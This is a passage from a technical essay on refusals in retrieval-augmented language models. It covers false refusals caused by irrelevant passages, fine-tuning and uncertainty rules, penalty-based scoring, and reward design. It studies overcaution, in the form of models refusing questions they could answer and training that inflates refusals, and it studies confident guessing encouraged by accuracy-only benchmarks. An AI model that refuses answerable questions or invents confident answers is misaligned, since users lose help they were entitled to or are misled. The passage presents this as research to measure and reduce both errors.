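The model never refused a question it could answer from memory when it was given no passages, but it refused 35.5% of these questions when given ten irrelevant ones. Including one supporting passage among the ten eliminated the refusals. Zhou and colleagues also found that adding ten more irrelevant passages made little difference to how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. In English, Llama 3.1 8B also refused many more highly known questions when every passage was irrelevant.

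Irrelevant passages reduced correct answers to known questions by about 64 percentage points. Refusals account for 35.5 points of that drop and additional wrong answers for the other 28, so a developer who noticed only the refusals would underestimate how badly the passages disrupted the model's recall. A second measure in the paper, meant to capture much the same thing, fell less, from 57.9% to 19.1%.

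The last column shows what Zhou and colleagues call overall accuracy, which counts proper refusals as successes and so can hide a loss of correct answers. Overall accuracy fell from 42.7% to 29.0%, while correct answers fell from 40.0% of all questions to 10.7%.

### Two ways to train a model to refuse

Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen, which means training it further on a set of examples, and compared two methods.

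*R-tuning* trains a model to refuse questions it cannot answer from memory. It first finds the training questions that the model gets wrong and makes "I don't know" the target response for them. For the other questions, the target is the correct answer.

*In-context fine-tuning* puts passages into the training examples, so the model practises with the kind of prompt it will receive in use. Zhou and colleagues tried four versions with the same training questions:

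- With irrelevant passages only, the target is the right answer if the model knows it and a refusal if it doesn't.
- With supporting passages only, the target is always the right answer.
- With both kinds of passage together, the target is again always the right answer.
- The mixed version combines the examples from the first and third versions.

The published rates fit a test of 300 questions, 152 of which the model should have been able to answer from memory. They imply these counts:

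| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: correct | wrong | false refusals | proper refusals | One supporting passage among ten: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 159 | 54 | 55 | 259 |
| R-tuning | 25 | 60 | 103 | 112 | 238 |
| In-context, irrelevant passages | 100 | 73 | 41 | 86 | 193 |
| In-context, supporting passages | 120 | 180 | 0 | 0 | 248 |
| In-context, both together | 129 | 171 | 0 | 0 | 246 |
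| In-context, mixed examples | 123 | 159 | 3 | 15 | 248 |

R-tuning made the problem much worse. With ten irrelevant passages, the model falsely refused 103 of the 152 questions it should have known, or 67.8%. It gave fewer correct answers than before, but its overall accuracy by the researchers' measure rose from 29.0% to 45.7% because it made twice as many proper refusals. Even without any passages, it falsely refused 10.5% of known questions, while the model without R-tuning refused none of them.

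All four versions of in-context fine-tuning reduced false refusals, and when every passage was irrelevant, they at least tripled the number of correct answers. As expected, the versions whose training targets were all answers never refused.

### Why fewer refusals did not always mean more correct answers

The model trained with irrelevant passages refused more questions than the untrained model (127 against 109), but it gave three times as many correct answers. It had become better at ignoring the passages and using its memory. It refused fewer of the questions it could answer from memory, and was far less likely to be wrong when it did answer them. It refused more of the questions it couldn't answer from memory.

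Stopping a model from refusing does not restore its ability to answer from memory, because irrelevant passages may also corrupt the answer it gives instead. The model trained with supporting passages never refused, but it got 34.2% of known questions wrong when the passages were irrelevant. It also answered every question it didn't know, which is why it gave 180 wrong answers in all.

Training on irrelevant passages made the model refuse too often when the search succeeded. Given a supporting passage, it refused 69 of the 300 questions and gave 66 fewer correct answers than the untrained model. It had apparently learned to refuse whenever its memory failed, even if the prompt contained the answer. The paper's accuracy figure for this case, 78.7%, understates the problem because it counts 43 of the 69 refusals as proper. Those refusals were scored by what the model knew without passages, although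 the prompt contained support for the answer. The model answered only 64.3% of the questions correctly.

Which model is best thus depends on how often the search succeeds. If a system's questions are split between the two conditions in the table, the model trained on irrelevant passages gives more correct answers than the untrained one only when the search fails for roughly half of the questions or more. The mixed version gives more correct answers than the untrained model when the search fails for more than about 11% of them. It also gives no more wrong answers than the untrained model when every passage is irrelevant, so it is the more attractive choice for a general assistant, although it rarely refuses.

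### Asking first whether the model knows

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce false refusals with a rule that software applies to the model's answers, based on a measure of uncertainty. One simple measure is agreement among sampled answers. If 12 of 16 answers give the same date, agreement is 0.75, and lower agreement indicates greater uncertainty. In these tests, agreement generally matched accuracy better than the confidence the model stated in words.

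The obvious rule is a single threshold, which refuses whenever the model's answers from the passages are too uncertain. But irrelevant passages make the model uncertain about things it knows, so this rule discards many good answers. The researchers' alternative has two stages:

1. Measure the model's uncertainty without passages, and again with them. If it is low without passages, the model probably knows the answer and can use its memory. The change between the two measurements helps to show whether the passages supplied knowledge the model lacked.
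2. If neither the memory nor the passages seem to hold the answer, apply the refusal threshold.

The researchers chose the thresholds by trying many values on a separate set of questions. Here are the results with ten irrelevant passages, for the untrained model and two of the fine-tuned ones:

| Model | Rule | Known questions refused | Known questions answered wrongly | Correct answer or proper refusal, all questions |
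|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | None | 35.5% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| | Single threshold | 77.0% | 14.5% | 43.7% |
| | Two stages | 28.2% | 10.4% | 52.3% |
| Trained with irrelevant passages | None | 27.0% | 15.8% | 62.0% |
| | Single threshold | 46.2% | 9.8% | 67.3% |
| | Two stages | 17.6% | 5.9% | 72.9% |
| Trained with supporting passages | None | 0% | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| | Single threshold | 24.3% | 24.0% | 68.3% |
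| | Two stages | 10.6% | 17.8% | 69.7% |

For all three models, the two-stage rule led to fewer false refusals and fewer wrong answers to known questions than the single threshold. In another misleading improvement, the single threshold raised the untrained model's score from 29.0% to 43.7% while making it refuse 77.0% of known questions.

The size of the gain for the untrained model is doubtful. Its refusal and error rates under the two-stage rule imply that it answered about 61% of known questions correctly, but the paper's combined score for answer quality, 0.240 out of 1, is much too low for that. The comparison also covers only prompts in which every passage was irrelevant, which favours a rule that falls back on memory. It doesn't measure how many good answers the rule would lose when the search finds relevant passages.

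Setiawan's answer comparison treated disagreement with the model's memory as a reason to refuse, which lost many good answers. Zhou and colleagues instead treat a confident answer from memory as a reason to answer, which suits users who only want a correct answer but not those who need a source. Their rule also takes more computation. If it samples 16 answers with passages and 16 without, the model must generate 32 answers per question instead of one.

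### Why retrieval can also make models refuse less

These results seem to contradict those of Joren and colleagues, whose models refused less often with retrieval than without it. But most of the pages in that comparison were sufficient, whereas Zhou and colleagues deliberately made every passage irrelevant. In Zhou and colleagues' data, one supporting passage was enough to reduce refusals to zero.

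Retrieval's effect on refusals also depends on how often a model refuses without it. Untrained Qwen refused only 2.7% of all questions without passages, so retrieval could hardly reduce its refusals. With ten irrelevant passages it refused 36.3%, so a search that failed for 8% of questions would be enough to raise its overall refusal rate. Joren and colleagues' models refused between a third and all of the questions without retrieval, so retrieval could reduce their refusals much more.

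Retrieval can make the same model more likely to refuse some questions and less likely to refuse others. Thakur and colleagues tested models with a single search and with no retrieval on their *Minecraft* benchmark, which has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. In 33 of 40 configurations, models with the search refused more of the unanswerable questions and attempted more of the answerable ones. The search had returned the intended passage for 91.0% of the answerable questions. An average refusal rate across a whole test set is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a search fails.

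### Random passages and near misses

The 2024 experiments on replacing passages used cruder substitutes. Wen, Howe and Wang (2024), in *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, gave six models the right passage, no passage, or a passage that belonged to a randomly chosen other question. The prompt told the models to reply "Unanswerable" when unsure. These are the refusal rates on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0:

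| Model | Right passage | No passage | Random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 40.0% | 100.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.7% | 40.8% | 99.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 44.7% | 59.5% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.1% | 49.4% | 94.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 13.3% | 84.1% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | 95.6% | 99.8% |

Every model refused more often with a random passage than with none. Wen and colleagues did not sort the questions by what each model knew, but GPT-4o's scores show that it lost correct answers. On the answerable questions, where marks depend on how many words match the reference answer, it earned roughly 26% of the available marks without passages and almost none with a random passage. Its score on the full test still rose, from 46.6 to 50.0, because half of the questions were unanswerable and it now refused nearly all of those too.

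Keeping the right passage and adding a random one did not change GPT-4o's refusals on these questions. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that having a supporting passage matters far more than how many irrelevant passages surround it.

Real searches seldom return a passage about a completely different subject. Such passages are easy to dismiss, and a model may learn little from training on them. In *Answerability in Retrieval-Augmented Open-Domain Question Answering*, Abdumalikov, Minervini and Kementchedjhieva (2024) trained T5-XL, an older language model, to reply "unanswerable" when a question came with a random passage, and it did so 98.0% of the time. They then had ChatGPT write passages that discussed the question without answering it. One passage, written for the question of who plays King Joffrey, praised the actor's performance but never named him. The model refused only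 1.1% of the time when given passages of this kind.

The model had apparently learned to check whether the passage was on the same subject as the question, not whether it contained the answer. Adding the unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0 to the training data raised the refusal rate to 99.9%. Abdumalikov and colleagues report this only for questions that the model should refuse, so it may also have begun refusing more questions that it should answer.

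Newer models also refuse less when the passages are close to the question's subject, though the difference is smaller. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) tested models on legal questions after removing the passages that could answer them. The models refused 95.0% of the time when given random passages and 74–77% of the time when given the best remaining matches from three ordinary search methods.

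The clearest evidence that the passage's content causes these refusals comes from an experiment by Rayeed and colleagues that kept the question the same. They took 130 pages that named the disease a drug treats and edited each in two ways. One edit deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease, and the other replaced the disease's name with the name of its broader family. Models of 7–8 billion parameters refused 17.4 percentage points less often when the page gave the family name than when the sentences were deleted. For questions about which species interact, the difference was 27.7 points.

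The models could refuse less often and still lose correct answers. OLMo 2 7B correctly identified the disease that lovastatin treats when it had no page, but chose a related disease after reading a page that said only "hyperlipidemia". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Cheng and colleagues (a different Cheng from the one on the FACTS team), in which six models disregarded a learned answer in over 60% of cases when a passage, even an irrelevant one, preceded the question. That figure does not separate refusals from wrong answers.

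These experiments suggest that models tend to refuse questions they could answer from memory when given an unrelated passage, and more often answer wrongly when given a similar passage that lacks the answer. Zhou and colleagues' passages, which resembled the questions, caused both problems. This pattern would also explain why better search can reduce refusals even when it doesn't find the answer. When Thakur and colleagues added query rewriting and a second ranking step to their search, all 12 models they tested made fewer proper refusals.

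### How much comes from the prompt

Some of these refusals happen because the models are following instructions. Wen and colleagues told the models to answer "using following documents" when they supplied a passage and left those words out when they didn't. The wording, as well as the random passage, may therefore have contributed to the rise in GPT-4o's refusals from 40.0% to 100.0%.

Another part of their prompt had the opposite effect. For BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, the prompt told the models to answer only "yes" or "no" before it allowed "Unanswerable". With random passages, none of the six models refused any questions. Without passages, GPT-4o refused 45.7% of the questions and answered 48.6% of the full set correctly. It was right about nine times in ten when it did answer, so it clearly knew many of the answers. With random passages, its accuracy fell to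 33.6%. It lost correct answers by answering wrongly, often with a mistaken "no", rather than by refusing.

Removing the yes-or-no request raised or lowered the refusal rate, depending on the model. In a test on BioASQ without passages, Flan-T5's refusal rate rose from 0% to 80.0%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 36.4% to 29.3%.

Canedo's experiment best shows how much the prompt and the facts each matter in larger models, because it varied them separately. The strict prompt suppressed far more answers from memory than irrelevant facts did. The prompt may matter less for small models. Zhou and colleagues tried several prompts and varied the number and position of passages, and concluded that the key factor was whether any passage supported the answer.

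A more specific instruction doesn't necessarily help a model refuse the right questions. Rayeed and colleagues told their models to decline when a page named only a broad category. Refusals rose by 15.2 points on such pages, but also by 9.1 points on pages that named the exact answer, where correct answers fell by 6.3 points.

### Larger and newer models

GPT-4o's results on SQuAD 2.0 show that large models can fail this way too, at least when the prompt tells them to use the documents. Within one model family, larger models may even refuse more often. Rayeed and colleagues found that when the pages mentioned neither the disease nor its family, Qwen2.5 declined 20.6% of questions with half a billion parameters, 83.8% with 7 billion and 85.6% with 14 billion. Those figures include questions the models didn't know the answers to, so we can't tell how many of the refusals were false by the ability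 standard.

Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between the rate of proper refusals and either size or release date across their 27 more recent models. However, this result concerns the opposite error, answering when the model should refuse, because their unanswerable questions are about things the models should have had no chance to learn. Larger models answered more of the answerable questions correctly. If a model knows more but is no better at judging when to refuse, it can lose more correct answers through unnecessary refusals.

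The newest models may be more likely to lose correct answers in ways other than false refusals. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the evidence from their index, Claude Opus 5.5 still answered about 92% of the questions, more than half of them wrongly. In that test, it can have lost at most about 8 correct answers per 100 questions to false refusals.

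## Choosing how cautious a system should be

Whether Claude Opus 5.5 should have refused more questions in that test depends on how bad a wrong answer is compared with a refusal. A developer with even a rough numerical estimate of this can work out when the system should answer.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Score a correct answer 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k, where k is the penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − k(1 − p). Answering beats refusing when this is above zero, which happens when

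p > k ÷ (1 + k).

| Penalty k | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score of an answer that is 60% likely to be right | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

If wrong answers do no harm, the system should always guess. But it should decline even when it is 80% sure if a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

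The rule is older than language models. Engineers call the choice to decline a *reject option*. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out the best way to use it in pattern-recognition systems, such as those that read printed characters. Chow's system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold that depends on the costs of errors and rejections. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a theory of the trade-off between coverage and the error rate on accepted inputs.

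### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models count only correct answers, which amounts to setting k to 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps to explain why models keep stating falsehoods confidently. A refusal scores 0, but a guess might score 1, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits it is unsure. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, and so they favour models that guess.

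Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Adding retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still pays whenever the search fails to produce a confident answer. Their remedy is to put the penalty in the question. The instruction might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake costs 3 points. (The paper says 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

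Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, without supporting documents, and stated how much credit a refusal would earn. The models refused more often when the stakes were higher, but not often enough. At credit levels equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better to refuse every question. Newer models may judge their chances better, but a developer who writes the stakes into a prompt still has to check how the model responds.

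### The break-even penalty

The penalty can also help a developer choose between two prompts without estimating the chance that each answer is right. Compared with a loose prompt, a strict one loses a point for each correct answer it gives up and gains k points for each wrong answer it avoids. It therefore scores higher when k is greater than

correct answers lost ÷ wrong answers avoided.

This ratio is the *break-even penalty*. In the earlier invented example of 100 questions, the strict prompt lost 20 correct answers and avoided 21 wrong ones, so its break-even penalty is 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.95.

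| Penalty k | Loose prompt (65 correct, 28 wrong) | Strict prompt (45 correct, 7 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 45 |
| 1 | 37 | 38 |
| 3 | −19 | 24 |
| 9 | −187 | −18 |

At a penalty of 1 the two prompts score almost the same, and at 3 the strict prompt scores far higher. At 9 both score below zero, so refusing every question would be better than using either. A system scores above zero only if its selective accuracy is above k ÷ (1 + k), where k is the penalty. At a penalty of 9 that threshold is 90%, and the strict prompt reaches only 86.5%.

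For the permission to refuse that Setiawan added, the ratio is 173 ÷ 205, or about 0.84. If all the near misses that exact matching rejected were correct, it rises to 307 ÷ 71, or about 4.3. A developer whose penalty lies between these two can't tell from the results whether the permission helps. The results also cover only questions with supportive passages. A system that sometimes retrieves false passages would have a lower break-even penalty, because refusing those questions loses few correct answers.

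The same calculation applies to some earlier comparisons. Refusing every question whose evidence was missing from the index would have broken even at a penalty of about 0.05 for Qwen3-8B and 0.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. In FACTS Search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave fewer correct answers than o3 but also fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher than o3 at any penalty above about 0.5. It scores higher than Gemini 3 Pro only at penalties above about 3.7.

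The ratio can also show whether a method is choosing the right answers to withhold. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice, then judge whether its two answers agreed, and refuse if they did not. Their published scores, from a run in which the prompt stated no penalty, imply these results:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | about 0.5 |
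| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | about 0.2 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | about 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | about 0.3 |

With the check, each model lost far fewer correct answers than wrong ones. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank all four models lower with the check than without it.

### A benchmark with a penalty of 1

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The benchmark subtracts a point for each wrong answer and gives refusals zero, so k is 1, and scores can range from −100 to 100. It tests what models can recall without retrieval, so a high score is no evidence that a model handles retrieved passages well. At its launch, Artificial Analysis (2025), which runs the benchmark, reported that all but three models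 were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

The scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Yet Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, 68%. Judging by the published figures, it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, while Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable 5.1 would therefore rank above Gemini 4 Carbon if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.5.

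Kalai and colleagues want such penalties in the main rankings that developers follow, because a separate benchmark is easy to ignore. Artificial Analysis has partly done this in its overall Intelligence Index. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the index, and avoiding wrong answers contributes 5%.

### What a single penalty leaves out

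A single penalty treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less damage than misstating a lift's weight limit. A workplace assistant could use a low penalty for questions about canteen hours and a high one for questions about chemical safety, but it would have to recognise which kind of question it had received.

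The basic rule also gives a correct answer full marks even if the user can't check it, and it assumes that a refusal is worth nothing. Suppose instead that a correct answer without support is worth v and a refusal is worth r. The system should then give an unsupported answer when

p > (k + r) ÷ (k + v).

A lawyer who needs a citation might value an unsupported correct answer at 0.25. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a value of 0 for a refusal, the threshold rises from 50% to 80%. If an unsupported correct answer is worth nothing, the threshold is 100% and the system should never answer without support, as the evidence standard requires. If it is worth as much as a supported one, the formula reduces to the basic rule, which is a practical version of the ability standard. The two standards therefore differ in how much a correct answer without a source is worth.

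The value of a refusal depends on what the user does next. If a refusal sends an employee to a colleague who knows the answer, it might be worth 0.5, which raises the threshold for an ordinary answer from 50% to 75% when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. For a midwife in Zanzibar with nobody else to ask, a refusal may leave a patient untreated. If that refusal is worth −0.5, the threshold falls to 25%, although the penalty for a wrong dose would surely be higher than 1. Users rarely tell a system these values, so the developer has to estimate them.

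### Moving along the curve and shifting it

To apply the rule to individual answers, a system needs a score for how likely each draft answer is to be right. It can then give the answers that score above a threshold and refuse the other questions. A *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among the given answers against coverage, for every possible threshold. Many papers plot selective accuracy instead of the error rate, which turns the curve upside down.

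Lowering the threshold moves the system along the curve, towards more answers and usually more errors. The penalty for a wrong answer determines when to stop lowering it, because it sets how likely the additional answers must be to be correct. Average accuracy is misleading here. In the invented example, 70% of the loose prompt's answers are correct, so it seems acceptable at a penalty of 2, which requires 67%. But only 20 of the 41 answers gained by switching from the strict prompt to the loose one are correct, and at that penalty the loose prompt scores 9 while the strict prompt scores 31.

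Changing the threshold does not make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 65 of 100 draft answers are right. With a random score, about 65% of the given answers will be right wherever the developer sets the threshold, so refusing more questions lowers coverage without improving accuracy. With a perfect score, the system could give all 65 right answers and refuse the other 35 questions. Real scores fall between these extremes, and a better score means fewer errors at the same coverage.

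Much of a prompt's effect on caution may be to move the system along its risk-coverage curve. Setiawan used the models' stated confidence to measure the area under each policy's curve, which is roughly the average error rate across coverage levels. The area was 0.451 for the baseline, 0.434 with permission to refuse, 0.430 with the instruction to reason first, and 0.451 and 0.452 for the two checks against memory. The policies changed how often the models answered from good passages by up to 58 percentage points, but hardly improved how well stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones.

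With supportive passages and the baseline prompt, stated confidence also differed from actual accuracy by about 37 percentage points on average. A developer therefore can't assume that an answer with a stated confidence of 90 has a 90% chance of being right. It is safer to try several confidence thresholds on questions with known answers and keep the one with the best total score.

Some thresholds give little control. Setiawan's answer comparison refuses when the answer from the passages and the answer from memory share too few words. Raising the required overlap from 0 to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the answer rate on good passages from 79.3% to 46.3%. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 lowered the rate only from 35.3% to 32.6%.

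### Combining confidence with sufficient context

Joren and colleagues looked for a better score by combining the model's confidence with their label for sufficient context. Their method, *selective generation*, has four steps:

1. The model answers the question from the passages.
2. It estimates the probability that its answer is correct. For open models, the researchers sampled 20 answers per question and asked the model five times whether the answer was correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they asked for the two likeliest answers and the probability of each.
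3. A separate model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
4. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to past examples, turns the probability and the label into one score for the risk of a wrong answer. The system refuses when the risk is too high.

The developer can change the threshold without retraining the model or rewriting its prompt. A medical service and a general assistant could therefore use the same model, with a stricter threshold for the medical service.

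The method raised selective accuracy by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the most accurate end of the curve and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage.

Adding the sufficiency label did not help Gemma on MuSiQue, where the fitted formula gave the label a weight of zero. Joren and colleagues suggest that Gemma was right so rarely on these questions (18.4% of the time) that its low confidence already predicted most of the errors. Their labelling method may also have contributed. FLAMe can read only a short text at once, so they split each context into 1,600-token chunks and called the context sufficient if any chunk was. MuSiQue questions need two to four facts, and FLAMe could wrongly call the context insufficient if those facts are in different chunks.

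### Checking the answer after writing it

A label for sufficient context indicates whether the passages support *some* answer, but the model may give a different one. In *Generate but Verify*, Filice, Haramaty and colleagues (2025) therefore check the answer the model has written. The system generates an answer and predicts whether the passages support it. If it predicts that they don't, it uses a fallback, such as refusing, answering from memory or calling a larger model.

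For models with up to 10 billion parameters, the checker is a small entailment model. It scores how well each passage supports a sentence such as "The answer to the question 'who sang *I'm gonna run away from you*?' is: 'Tami Lynn'" and keeps the highest score. Larger models check their own answers.

Filice and colleagues compared checking an answer after the model gives it with making a judgment before the model answers, using six models and three sets of factual questions. Their precision is the share of answers marked as supported that really were. Their recall is the share of answerable questions that received a supported answer and the right mark, so it drops if the model refuses or makes a mistake. Checking afterwards gave the better combination of precision and recall for every model. With the same answering prompt, it scored only 1.4–4.8 points out of 100 higher than making no check.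 For the two models with about 70 billion parameters, telling the model to say "DONT KNOW" came within about a point of the best method, but that instruction has no threshold a developer can adjust to reduce errors.

They also replaced the sufficiency label in Joren and colleagues' method with this check. The table gives the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage, where higher is better.

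| Model | Natural Questions: confidence alone | with sufficiency | with answer check | BioASQ: confidence alone | with sufficiency | with answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 3B | 69.7 | 69.4 | 74.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 67.6 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 76.7 | 76.5 | 77.5 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 68.3 | 67.3 | 72.9 | 25.5 | 22.7 | 31.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 67.3 | 70.1 | 74.3 | 58.8 | 60.7 | 66.4 |
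| Llama 3 70B | 74.8 | 78.9 | 79.6 | 71.5 | 74.9 | 76.5 |

The answer check was best in all ten comparisons. In Filice and colleagues' table, adding sufficiency to confidence did slightly to clearly worse than confidence alone in six of the ten, although they say it never did worse. All six used Falcon 3 or the smallest Llama. Their method has the answering model judge sufficiency itself, so a weak model may produce poor sufficiency labels. Joren and colleagues' gains may therefore depend on using a model that judges sufficiency well.

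Letting the model answer from memory when the check failed raised accuracy on BioASQ by 10.4% for Llama 3 70B and 8.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B. The gain was 2–3% for the smaller Llama models and almost nothing for the Falcon models, which presumably could answer fewer questions from memory. Most models gained little or nothing on the other two question sets. The passages in those sets were enough to answer about 82% of the questions, compared with 50% in BioASQ, so there were fewer failed searches for the fallback to make up for.

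Letting the model fall back on its memory recovers correct answers that a strict prompt would lose, but makes the system less faithful. Filice and colleagues also tried passing unsupported cases from Falcon 3 3B to Llama 3 70B. Accuracy rose as the larger model answered more of the questions. With better checks, the system reached the same accuracy while passing on fewer questions, which saves money.

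None of these checks protects against a false passage. The altered passage about Anne Archer implies that she sang the song, so an accurate checker would approve that answer. The questions were also short factual ones that a single passage could answer, so the results may not hold for longer answers.

### Partial answers, labels, questions and further searches

A system that is unsure of a specific answer can give a broader one instead of refusing. Suppose a page suggests lovastatin treats familial hyperlipidemia but names only hyperlipidemia. The specific answer might be 60% likely to be right and worth 1, while the broader one is 95% likely to be right and worth 0.6. With no penalty for wrong answers, the specific answer has a higher expected score (0.60 against 0.57). With a penalty of 1, the broader answer scores higher (0.52 against 0.20). Even with a penalty of 9, the broader answer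 is still better than refusing (0.12 against 0).

Kalai and colleagues recommend much the same in their 2025 paper. Their ideal model gives the most useful response that meets the required level of confidence. If it isn't confident of the exact date of someone's birthday, it could answer "sometime in autumn" instead of inventing a date. Most benchmarks would give that answer no credit, but Artificial Analysis counts partial answers separately from correct and incorrect ones, so the model would not be marked wrong.

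An answer from memory can be useful if the user knows where it came from, as in "The passages do not name the singer. From general knowledge, it was Tami Lynn." Such a label should reduce the harm of a mistake if users pay attention to it. If the penalty for a mistake is 3 without a label and 1 with one, the system can give labelled answers that are more than 50% likely to be right, rather than the 75% needed without a label.

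The model's hedging is a poor substitute for such a label. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of the answers that models hedged without being asked to were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged answers. About three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. A label is probably more reliable if software adds it whenever a support check fails, since it then doesn't depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty.

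If the question is ambiguous, the best response may be to ask the user something like "Which Mia do you mean?" Models often guess instead. When the same study gave models questions that left out what or whom they were about, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, and only 27 of the 471 (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing information. At a penalty of 1, guesses with this success rate score slightly worse than refusing, so asking is better if the user doesn't mind replying. If there are only two Mias, the system could also answer for both, which saves the user a step.

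Another search is worthwhile if the expected gain outweighs the delay. Suppose a second search has a 40% chance of finding the answer, and the model would then be right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the expected gain over refusing is 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.32. This assumes that the system still refuses if the second search also fails, which is optimistic because the models in Thakur and colleagues' *Minecraft* tests made fewer proper refusals when they could search again.

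## Training models to answer or refuse according to the evidence

A developer can train the model itself to judge whether the passages justify an answer, whereas thresholds, checks and labels leave the model unchanged. This training can make false refusals more common, as R-tuning did for Zhou and colleagues' model.

### What a reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, software gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The table shows three simple ways to reward a question-answering model.

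| Passages | Response | Reward correct answers only | Also give 0.5 for any refusal | Reward only what the evidence justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficient | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficient | Refusal | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Correct answer, from memory or luck | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Invented answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insufficient | Refusal | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

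If training rewards only correct answers, a refusal earns no more than an invented answer. This encourages guessing, just as accuracy scores do, and the model learns to invent an answer when the evidence is missing.

Rewarding every refusal can teach a model to refuse too often. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.5, a model with a 40% chance of reading the passages correctly averages 0.4 by answering and 0.5 by refusing. It therefore learns to refuse even when the passages contain the answer. Once it stops answering, it also stops getting the rewards that would teach it to read better.

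The reward in the last column removes both faults, but only if the model can distinguish passages that are sufficient to answer the question from those that aren't. Suppose a model can't, but gets 60% of its answers right when the context is sufficient. If half of the training questions have sufficient context, its average reward is 0.3 for always answering and 0.5 for always refusing. If three-quarters do, the averages are 0.45 for always answering and 0.25 for always refusing. The mix of training questions can therefore matter as much as the choice of reward.

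### Teaching refusal by example

The simplest alternative to training with a reward is to fine-tune the model on examples of refusals. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 2,000 questions with their passages. In one version, the target response was always the reference answer. In two others, they changed 400 of the targets to "I don't know", choosing them at random in one version and only from questions with insufficient context in the other. They trained and tested separately on MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

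| Training | MuSiQue: correct | refused | wrong | HotpotQA: correct | refused | wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Reference answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

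Adding "I don't know" examples to the reference answers used in training made the model refuse slightly more often and answer fewer questions correctly. But the untrained model refused more often than either trained version, while also giving more correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

The training examples may explain much of this failure. About 56% of the HotpotQA contexts, or roughly 1,100 of the 2,000, were insufficient, yet at most 400 had "I don't know" as the target. The other 700 or so trained the model to answer without enough evidence. Joren and colleagues also kept the checkpoint that gave the most correct answers, which favours models that rarely refuse, and they report that training was unstable. For these reasons, the trial is weak evidence against teaching refusal by example.

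### How Trust-Align builds its training data

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, show the model a good and a bad response to the same question. Their method, Trust-Align, uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the good response more likely relative to the bad one. They build the pairs in five steps:

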